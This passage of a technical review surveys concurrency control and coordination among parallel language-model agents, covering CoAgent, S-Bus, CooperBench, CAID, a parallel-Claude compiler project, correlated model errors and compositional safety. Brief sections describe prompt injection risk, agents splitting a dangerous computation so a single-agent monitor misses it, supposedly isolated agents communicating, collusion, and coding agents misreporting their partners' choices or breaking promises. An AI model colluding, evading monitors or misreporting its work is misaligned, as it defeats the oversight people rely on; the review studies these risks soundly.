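Undoing a change requires preparation. For example, a tool has to save a copy of a database before deleting it. Each CoAgent tool that changes something therefore has one part that saves what a reversal will need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. An agent can't take an irreversible action, such as making a payment, until every agent before it in the order has finished.

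Each tool also has to declare what it reads and changes, so agents cannot use a command line freely. CoAgent therefore includes a ToolSmith, a separate agent that builds new tools on request and may inspect the system but not change it. In a test on 71 maintenance tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools, and the agent that used them solved 63 tasks. An agent with an ordinary command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the list of tools, which gave the agent ideas about what to check. The result therefore provides little evidence about concurrency control.

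### Ten contended workloads

For the main comparison, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-maintenance tasks from existing benchmarks. None of the original tasks conflicted over the same data, so the researchers wrote a conflicting second task for each one. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model. A run passed if its result matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

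| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | about 1.5× | about the same | 13% of runs pass |
| **Two-phase locking** | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| **Optimistic control** | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| **CoAgent** | 1.4× | 1.15× | pass rate within 5% of taking turns |

Locking and optimistic control both raised the pass rate sharply but eliminated nearly all the time savings from working in parallel, while CoAgent preserved most of them.

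The researchers chose every pair to conflict, so the 13% pass rate without coordination is not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice. This choice also created the worst conditions for locking and optimistic control. Each workload had only two agents. With more agents, one late in the order could receive many more notifications, and the researchers did not test how well it would handle them.

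CoAgent guarantees serializability under three assumptions about the agents. Each agent must be able to complete its task alone. Each must act on shared data only through tools with accurate declarations, and must read its notifications before its next step. When an agent receives a notification, it must correctly judge whether the change matters and repair exactly the work that depended on it.

The assumption about judgement failed in five of the 100 CoAgent runs, when an agent misjudged the relevance of a notification. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often. Until then, the choice of method depends on how much harm an error would do. An agent that wrongly dismisses a notification can leave the same undetected damage as an agent that never received one, whereas locking doesn't rely on the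 model's judgement of conflicts.

Where conflicts are rare, simpler methods may be good enough. In a test with GPT-4o mini, Khan found that optimistic control used extra tokens in proportion to the share of attempts the system rejected, with roughly one repeated attempt per rejection. At a rejection rate of 10%, that comes to about 11% more tokens. In the three workflows described earlier, the most precise comparison showed an overhead of about 8% in one of them. Locking raised the cost of the overlapping pipeline by about 60% with GPT-4o and more than doubled it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those increases are much smaller than the tenfold penalty that Khan says researchers commonly assume.

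### Rejecting outdated work, or agreeing first

Unlike CoAgent, S-Bus (Khan, 2026) doesn't need a declaration for every tool. It is a server that holds the shared data and logs which version of each item it has sent to each agent. When an agent saves its work, S-Bus checks the log and rejects the save if any other item the agent fetched has since changed. The agent then has to fetch the new version and try again.

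In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django. Two of them read a shared description of the database, which specifies PostgreSQL, and start writing a migration script and tests. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite. Without S-Bus, the script and tests would be written for the wrong database, and no error would appear. S-Bus rejects both saves, and the agents redo the work for SQLite.

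Khan tested this on 80 runs in which four agents planned a data pipeline together. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of something the agent had fetched. With it on, none of 638 did. The second result mainly confirms that the check works as designed, since S-Bus rejects exactly these saves. The first is more informative because it shows how quickly agents' information goes out of date when four of them read one another's work. The drawback of the check was that S-Bus rejected almost as many saves as it accepted, about 15 per run compared with 16.

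The log covers only what agents fetch from the server, but agents also use information they remember from earlier in the conversation. In one of Khan's workloads, only 26.1% of the items agents used at a given step were fetched at that step. The log also keeps earlier fetches, which cover much of the rest, but write skew can still occur through anything the log misses.

Preventing stale reads also did little for the quality of the work. When each agent had its own document to write, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether or not the agents had used outdated information. When the agents all wrote to the same document, S-Bus made the results worse. Every final document contradicted itself, compared with 85.6% when later saves overwrote earlier ones, because S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted. Khan therefore recommends it only when each agent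 has its own item to write.

*CoAct* describes a system in which agents jointly select every action that changes something, instead of deciding separately at the same time. Each agent can still use tools that change nothing whenever it likes, and it writes its important findings to a shared memory. With this system, the agents in the canary case could have noticed that one of them was about to copy an image that the other was about to replace.

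On mathematics, web research, financial analysis and assistance to users, CoAct's teams did better than single agents, agents that worked in parallel without communicating, and teams that communicated freely. Adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve the results. Joint selection takes time because agents that are ready to act have to wait for the others. CoAct adds this overhead before an action, whereas S-Bus adds overhead when an agent saves its work, and CoAgent adds it after a conflict, during repair.

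### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that many failures researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication are really failures of concurrency control. They support this partly by reinterpreting earlier counts of failures. MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, attributes 36.9% of them to misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues trace to stale reads and inconsistent data. In Silo-Bench, a test of agents that have to share information, 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. Yang and colleagues trace these to missing synchronisation and conflicting changes.

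The mapping is plausible, but the categories don't show which agent read or changed which data, or when. Two agents can misunderstand each other even if no data changes while they work. Two papers also describe the MAST study's findings differently. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan says concurrency failures are "largely absent" from such classifications because current benchmarks hardly test competition for shared data. Yet in *S-Bus*, Khan cites the same study as evidence that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents.

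A more direct test is to run the same agents one at a time. If the failure disappears, concurrency was probably the cause. Among the dining philosophers, taking turns ended the deadlocks for some models but not for others. Mraz and colleagues made a similar comparison on four coding tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as planners and workers, and got a different answer from one task to the next:

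- **A bug with detailed instructions:** agents that ran in parallel without coordination made some errors, but later agents repaired them. The work took as little as 1/2.4 of the time it took in sequence.
- **Two bugs with less complete guidance:** the planners produced faulty plans, whether or not the agents then worked in parallel.
- **A change to many parts of Django:** agents that took turns succeeded. Running them in parallel, with only the order of tasks fixed, saved about 40% of the time but caused stale reads and lost updates. A revised plan that also put tasks with conflicting data in order succeeded, and was 1.23 times as fast as taking turns.

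Concurrency was therefore the deciding problem in one of the four tasks, and planning was at fault in two, though four tasks are too few for a general estimate. Even in the Django change, one of the failures that Mraz and colleagues describe had little to do with timing. One agent removed an attribute that another agent relied on, because the planner had overlooked the dependency. The second agent started only after the first had finished, so better concurrency control would not have helped.

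Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that read or change shared data during long periods of reasoning, and they accept that other systems may fail for other reasons. The canary case shows that the problem occurs in such agents, but nobody has yet measured what share of failures it causes in ordinary use.

Yang and colleagues also answer several objections, including the claim that agents need only end up with the same data, however they get there. They reply that agents can agree on data that breaks the application's rules. S-Bus's shared documents support this, since every agent had the same self-contradictory text.

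Another objection is that better models will solve the problem unaided. Yang and colleagues reply that as the number of agents grows, a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the models are. They are right, but a conflict does not necessarily do damage. CoAgent's agents ran into conflicts by design and still reached a correct result in about 95% of runs, using a low-cost model. They could because the system notified them of what had changed, which the agents in the original canary run could have learned only by looking again.

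## Dividing one task among agents working in parallel

Locks, version checks and notifications work by detecting when agents use the same data, so they don't help when agents work on separate files and make different assumptions about how the parts will fit together. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a temperature in Celsius, while another writes a heating controller that expects Fahrenheit. Neither agent has read anything out of date or overwritten the other's work, and each file may pass its own tests, but the heating won't work properly. If one agent had worked after the other, it could have read the finished file and used the same unit.

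### Decisions that nobody announces

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, based its case against parallel agents on this problem. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines asking an agent for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its instructions and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

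Giving both subagents the full history of the project, instead of a short brief, makes such misreadings less likely. But the bird and the background may still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is drawing. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a bird also chooses its colours, scale and level of detail, even if the instructions don't mention them.

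The chance of a mismatch grows with the number of details. If two parts have to agree on ten such details, and agents working apart independently agree on each one 90% of the time, all ten will match only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Yan advised developers to rule out by default any design in which agents act without knowing what the others have decided. The simplest alternative is a single agent that does everything in sequence. If the task's history grows too long for the model's context, another model can compress it into key events and decisions, though Yan warned that this is hard to get right. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a later session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes from one agent to the next.

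Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published the day after Yan's article, describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search and starts three to five subagents that search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better on an internal test than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

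The two systems didn't have equal token budgets. Anthropic's single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic accepts that its multi-agent system works mainly because it helps spend enough tokens on a problem. Each subagent has its own context, so the team can also read more than would fit in a single agent's context.

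Yan and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of task. In Anthropic's example, one company's list of directors doesn't depend on another's, so agents can search almost independently and the lead agent can combine their lists. But the value of the bird in Yan's example depends on whether it matches the background. Anthropic also says that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that its approach is poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies.

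Even research that splits easily into parts needs a clear division of labour. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Duplicated searches waste money and can leave gaps, but in programming, two mismatched pieces of code can break the whole program.

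### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents code when they divide the work. The researchers wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add one feature each to the same program. The researchers checked that a single program could contain both features, but their own solutions to the two features conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks. Each agent works on its own copy and can message its partner at any time, but can't see the partner's code. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent add both features.

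| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Pairs' successes relative to one agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 315 (48.3%) | 183 (28.1%) | 58% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 307 (47.1%) | 168 (25.8%) | 55% |
| **MiniMax-M2** | 236 (36.2%) | 91 (14.0%) | 39% |
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B** | 141 (21.6%) | 87 (13.3%) | 62% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 41 (6.3%) | 30 (4.6%) | 73% |

Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents. Single agents also had to get both features right, so that requirement doesn't explain the drop. Better coders didn't necessarily lose less by working in pairs, and MiniMax-M2, which ranked in the middle on its own, lost the most. The test does favour single agents in one respect, because a feature changes only 52 lines on average and one agent can easily handle two.

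Messages between agents made almost no difference to success. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with them and 27.3% without. But messages reduced merge conflicts for most models. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents were good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing what the code should do.

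In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items, for example users by city, in Jinja2, a tool for filling in web page templates. One agent had to add an option that determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent said that its option should be off by default. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy and reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

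A merge can also lose work without warning. In another task, one agent added functions for registering text filters, while its partner rewrote a class in the same part of the file. The merge reported no conflicts, but the registration functions had disappeared, and the tests failed when importing one. The partner had predicted that the changes would combine cleanly.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plans but acted as if the partner's work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to share information or answer questions. An agent can't easily check a partner's promise when it can't see the partner's files. The researchers suggest agents exchange something checkable, such as the exact first line of a function, instead of a general assurance.

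*Silo-Bench* (2026) points to a similar weakness in agents that each start with only part of the information they need. In 1,620 experiments, the agents exchanged information and organised their communication in ways that suited the task, but failed to combine what they had learned. On complex tasks, the work of coordinating cancelled out all the gains from working in parallel. Teams in which a leader emerged spontaneously did worse on these tasks, because the leader became a bottleneck.

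Yang and colleagues, citing MAST among other work, put the failure rates of multi-agent systems at 41% to 86.7% on popular benchmarks. These rates alone don't show that dividing the work caused the failures, because a single agent might have failed just as often on the same tasks. CooperBench is more informative about the effect of dividing the work because it assigns the same two features to one agent and to a pair.

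### A manager, separate workspaces and tests

The agents in CooperBench had nobody to plan the work and no chance to repair the merged program. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested a system called CAID that provides both. A manager agent identifies how the parts of the task depend on each other and assigns engineer agents only the parts whose dependencies are complete. Each engineer works in its own copy of the project and tests its changes before submitting them. If the changes conflict with the main version, the same engineer fetches that version and resolves the conflict.

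They compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace, where the manager could only tell the engineers not to interfere with one another's work. PaperBench required agents to write code to reproduce 20 research papers, and Commit0-Lite required them to complete 16 Python libraries. All the scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
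| **Single agent** | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| **Team in a shared workspace** | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| **Team in separate workspaces (CAID)** | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On Commit0, where the existing files and tests show how the parts fit together, even the team with a shared workspace did better than a single agent. On PaperBench, where the manager has to infer the structure of the code from the paper, the team with a shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent.

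CAID's 6-point advantage over a single agent on PaperBench is an average of widely varying results. It scored higher on 13 papers and lower on 7. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.046, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The evidence on Commit0 is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006. A language model also assigned the PaperBench scores by judging the code, because running every reproduction in full would have cost too much.

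The CAID team also took more steps on PaperBench, averaging 168 to the single agent's 67, and cost about twice as much. Geng and Neubig raised the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 to see whether it could catch up, but its score fell slightly. The single agent had averaged only 67 steps under the lower limit, though, so it wouldn't have used the extra steps on many papers. A single agent that had to keep reviewing its work would be a better comparison.

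MiniMax 2.5, the weakest single agent, gained the most from CAID, with its PaperBench score rising from 10.5% to 36.1%. Working alone, it had scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, so much of the gain may come from avoiding complete failures.

CAID took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0, partly because it merges and tests changes one at a time. The argument for dividing these tasks is therefore that it improves the result, although people usually divide work to finish sooner.

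CAID's gains are consistent with CooperBench's losses because the setups differed. For CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues chose small features that overlap, and neither agent could fix the program after the merge. Geng and Neubig used large tasks, and CAID's manager tried to give closely connected files to the same engineer.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic described a much larger coding project with no manager. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini recounts how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

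Each agent worked on its own copy of the project. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only one claim and the other agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

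This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of unrelated tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. Claiming tasks couldn't prevent this symmetry trap because there was only one task to claim.

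Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he knew to be reliable. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Since the selections were random, different agents found different bugs. If 20 files each had a bug and each of 16 agents ended up working on one of them at random, the agents would work on about 11 different bugs on average, instead of all on the same one.

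The method finds faults that one file causes by itself. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler handled both, so the agents needed a further search to find them.

Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests to stop agents from submitting breaking changes, but the problem never went away completely. The agents also kept duplicating existing functions, so he assigned one agent to remove the duplicates. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

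Carlini didn't run a single agent with the same budget, so the project can't show how much the other 15 added. It does show that agents can build something large in parallel without a manager when they can use automatic tests to check whether it works. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But he stressed that good software depends on judgement, communication and clear abstraction, which are harder to test automatically.

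### One writer, several advisers

Cognition has also partly changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the company now uses several agents on one task but usually lets only one of them write code. He still sees little real use of groups in which many agents write at once. He argues that large demonstrations such as the compiler have "a simple, verifiable success criterion" that most real software lacks.

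One of Cognition's helper agents reviews code that Devin has written. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that the review works best when the reviewer has no access to the writer's earlier context, even though Yan's first principle in 2025 was to share context. A reviewer that starts afresh doesn't inherit the writer's assumptions or have to process hours of old notes. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which objections to act on.

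This exception makes sense because the reviewer doesn't write any code. If it misunderstands the design, Devin can ignore its advice and keep the program consistent, whereas a second agent writing code would build the same misunderstanding into the program.

In another arrangement, the agent that writes the code can consult a different model. This worked well when both models were strong, because the writer could get help with debugging or writing tests where the other model was better at them. It worked less well when the writer was a weaker model, because it often failed to identify when it needed help or what to ask.

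Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large job among other copies of Devin and combines their results. Yan says getting this to work took more effort than expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed the other agents had the same information they did. Agents didn't share discoveries that would have helped the others unless Cognition had designed the system to make them do so.

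### How many agents?

Adding agents helps only as long as there is separate work for them. Geng and Neubig found that four engineer agents did better on Commit0 than either two or eight. On PaperBench, using more than two increased time and cost but barely improved the score.

The manager divided work on simpy, a library for simulating processes, among four engineers by giving each one different files, and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight engineers, it assigned functions in the same file to several of them, and the result passed only 44.3%. The functions looked separate, but the engineers' changes to the file conflicted when merged into the main version.

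Khatua and colleagues found a steeper decline without a manager. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent also came with an extra feature, as in the main experiment, because more features had to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

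Both experiments are small, and their agents ran on models from 2025 or early 2026. The best number of agents may also differ between projects, since it depends on how many parts the manager can separate cleanly.

### What the remedies cost

Agents are less likely to make incompatible assumptions if someone settles the shared details before they start. A fixed interface specifies what each part receives and returns, so agents can write both sides independently. In the earlier example of ten unspoken details, settling five in advance would raise the chance of a complete match from 35% to 59%. The interface has to cover meaning as well as names. Specifying that the Jinja2 option existed would not have been enough, because the agents also needed the same default. However, someone has to foresee these details, and a later change to the interface may force every agent to redo its work.

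A single planner can settle such details and decide who does what. According to Yang and colleagues, a coding system called CodeR solved 22% of its tasks with a graph showing which steps depend on which, and 10% without it. But a planner's mistake affects the whole team. In one of two CAID runs on a machine-learning library, the manager assigned a crucial file to an engineer, and the team's code passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other run, the manager overlooked that file, and the code passed only 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent.

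Shared context gives agents the reasons behind earlier decisions, but each agent uses tokens to read it, and a long history can make a model's decisions worse. Shared context also can't include decisions that other agents are making at the same moment, so Yan's two subagents could still draw in different styles. They could avoid this by sending each other updates, although Anthropic's early research agents distracted one another with too many.

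Testing the combined program catches any mismatch the tests cover, whatever its cause. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends separate workspaces because they postpone conflicts until the merge, when standard tools can detect them. Those tools can detect overlapping edits, but only the tests revealed the missing filter functions in CooperBench. More checking takes time. On eight Commit0 libraries, a manager that reviewed every round of work raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the runs took 64% longer.

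The same paper describes a way to use parallel agents without dividing the task. Several agents each write a complete version of a feature, and the developers choose the best. The parts of each version are more likely to fit together because one agent wrote them all. However, three agents do three times the work to produce one feature. If the developers combine pieces of different versions instead of choosing one, they can reintroduce mismatches between the parts.

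Working in sequence avoids unseen decisions because each step begins after the previous one has finished. It usually takes longer, but how much longer depends on the task. Anthropic cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90% by running subagents and their tools in parallel, so doing that work in sequence would be much slower. On the coding tasks that Geng and Neubig tested, the single agent was faster and cheaper than the team, but the team scored higher.

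## Safety limits over many decisions at once

Agents can do damage together even when each one obeys its own limit and tests of the combined program show that all the parts fit. Suppose ten agents run machines on a circuit that is safe up to 100 units of power, and each agent may draw up to 20. If every agent draws its full 20, a checker that looks at one agent at a time will approve all ten, even though the total is 200.

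If ten agents share a circuit with a limit of 100 units, individual limits guarantee safety only by capping each agent at 10 units. That wastes capacity if the agents seldom need power at the same time. Suppose each agent needs 20 units 20% of the time and none otherwise. Their total use averages 40 units, but the circuit overloads whenever six or more need power at once. This happens 0.64% of the time if their needs are independent, and 20% of the time if all ten always need power at the same moments. A limit on average use would permit both cases, and constrained learning has the same weakness.

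Checking the total before acting helps only if the agent reserves its share in the same step. Otherwise two agents can both plan to use the same 20 spare units, which is a case of write skew.

### One failure on average

Small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose a group of agents makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63.2%. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 decisions fail, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

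| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected failures** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of at least one** | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| **Chance of ten or more** | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.0 | 31.6 |

Whether independent or correlated failures are worse depends on the harm. If each failure costs one refund, the expected cost is the same. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, independent failures are far more dangerous. If staff can repair a few failures a day but not 1,000 at once, correlated failures are worse.

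Decisions in most real systems fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. For n decisions with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 1,000 decisions and a failure probability of 0.001, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 10.

Correlation also makes a danger harder to notice. Suppose the agents make 1,000 decisions every day, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, and one day's failures don't affect the next. If failures are independent, the operators will probably see one in the first few days. If each day's failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 69% chance of a whole year without any (0.999³⁶⁵), and the operators may take that record as proof of safety.

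A developer who doesn't know how correlated the failures are can still limit the chance of at least one failure, because that chance is never greater than the sum of the chances for each decision. If each of 1,000 decisions has at most a 0.001% chance of failing, the chance of any failure is at most 1%. This standard is hard to verify, because testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system meets it.

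### Copies and their mistakes

Copies of one model can be close to the perfectly correlated case, particularly when they receive similar inputs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, addresses this indirectly. It says that because many people send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, and says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

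Suppose a million people send the same request and one in 1,000 intends harm. Each answer has only a 0.1% chance of helping such a person, but a policy of answering helps 1,000 of them. According to Anthropic, thinking in terms of policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, because checking each part separately would miss the harm.

The constitution also says Claude should be cautious before acting on its own judgement, partly because of its scale. Errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. Duplicated errors are correlated failures, but this passage is about how Claude should behave and doesn't provide a measure of how strongly failures are correlated.

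Switching to a model from another developer seems to give less protection than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models, using two leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would do so 33% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

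*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. As models improve, their errors may therefore become rarer but more alike.

Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time, independently, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

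These results come mostly from tests with fixed answers, where a misleading question can lead many models to the same mistake. Agreeing on a wrong answer is also different from failing on the same occasions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model and its checker make independent mistakes. If the first model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of those, one case in 10,000 gets through. If the checker shares the blind spots behind half of those mistakes, at least one case in 200 gets through.

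### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A group of agents can also be unsafe even when none of its members fails. Engineers call one form of this problem "feature interaction". For example, a telephone may have call waiting, which alerts a busy user to a second caller, and call forwarding, which sends that caller elsewhere. Each works on its own, but they can't both handle the same call.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes a similar risk in the software around a language model. Prompt injection, in which content contains hidden instructions for an agent, is more dangerous when the agent can both read untrusted content and use powerful tools. An agent with only one of these abilities would either read fewer hostile instructions or have less power to carry them out.

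Testers can look for such interactions by trying combinations of settings. A program with 20 on-off features has 1,048,576 configurations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for every pair of features. With these tests, testers will find any fault that a particular pair of settings always triggers, if they can recognise it, but may miss a fault that needs three settings at once. An overload on the electrical circuit needs six agents, so testing pairs of agents would not reveal it.

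Another approach is to use a shield, a component that stops unsafe actions before they take effect and substitutes safe ones. When several agents are learning together, a joint shield checks the combination of their actions. On the circuit, it would let any five agents draw 20 units each and make the others wait. A correct joint shield keeps the system out of unsafe states even while the agents are still learning, provided that the system starts in a safe state, the shield receives all the actions in time and predicts their effects correctly, and a safe alternative is always available.

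Barrier functions can enforce some joint limits without a central shield. A barrier function is a number h that is positive while the system is safe, together with a rule that limits how fast h can fall. Suppose two robots are 10 metres apart and must stay more than 2 metres apart, so h is 8. If the rule lets h fall by at most three quarters of its current value at each step, the robots can close the gap by at most 6 metres between them in the next step.

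The robots can divide this allowance and move at most 3 metres each. Over successive steps, h then falls from 8 to 2 to 0.5 and never reaches zero. If each robot used the whole allowance, they would together try to move 12 metres across a 10-metre gap and collide. The guarantee assumes that both robots follow the divided rule, measure the gap correctly and can slow down quickly enough.

Shields and barrier functions both need a definition of an unsafe state. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) instead considers which abilities a group of agents can reach together. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can post online. Neither can publish the records alone, but together they can. A diagram whose arrows each run from one ability to another can't represent this directly, because publishing them requires both abilities at once.

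Spera uses rules that each list all the abilities needed to gain another. The test starts with the agents' combined abilities, adds any ability whose requirements are all present, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If a forbidden ability never appears, the group can't gain it. The test takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules.

The guarantee holds only if the rules are complete and an ability, once gained, stays available. The method would therefore miss the overloaded circuit, where the danger depends on how much power the agents use. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once, but the figure doesn't show how many of these combinations are dangerous. Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ and cites a provisional patent on the method, accepts that the underlying mathematical observation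 isn't new.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result for agents that exchange messages. In a simple version, there are four agents, each safe alone. A1 sends the number 1 and A2 sends 2. B1 runs a dangerous program only if it receives 1, and B2 only if it receives 2.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | unsafe | safe |
| **A2** | safe | unsafe |

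Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. A1 with B2 is safe, and so is A2 with B1, so all four must be on the list. But A1 with B1 is unsafe even though both would be on the list, so no such list can exist.

A regulator could accept a stricter list that excludes B1 and B2, since each would run the dangerous program if it received a certain message. This rules out the safe pairs along with the unsafe ones. Franco and Gershenson show that even such a list isn't always enough, because two agents can divide a dangerous computation into parts that are harmless separately. Monitoring only one agent wouldn't reveal the danger. A monitor with access to both could, in principle, put the parts together, but the agents may belong to different companies with separate safety systems.

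Developers may also be wrong about which agents can communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on a case in which agents assumed to be isolated were not.

If the agents' memory, messages and running time are all limited, a checker can in principle examine the whole system. But if ten agents can each be in 1,000 states, the system has 10³⁰ joint states. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking the system is PSPACE-complete even when each agent is simple enough to check completely on its own. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular system with a simple structure, and they say that safe agents may be possible to build.

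Franco and Gershenson suggest asking a more limited question: does dangerous behaviour die out or spread once it appears? Suppose each agent that picks up the behaviour passes it to 0.8 others on average. A single case then leads to an average of five cases, including the first. If each agent passes it to 1.2 others, it can spread through much of a large population. They offer this as a possible measure for the near term, not as a solution.

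### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together, such as when two coding agents take the same job. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals harm one another. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate at other people's expense, and the paper's case studies include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Better communication can reduce miscoordination but also make collusion easier.

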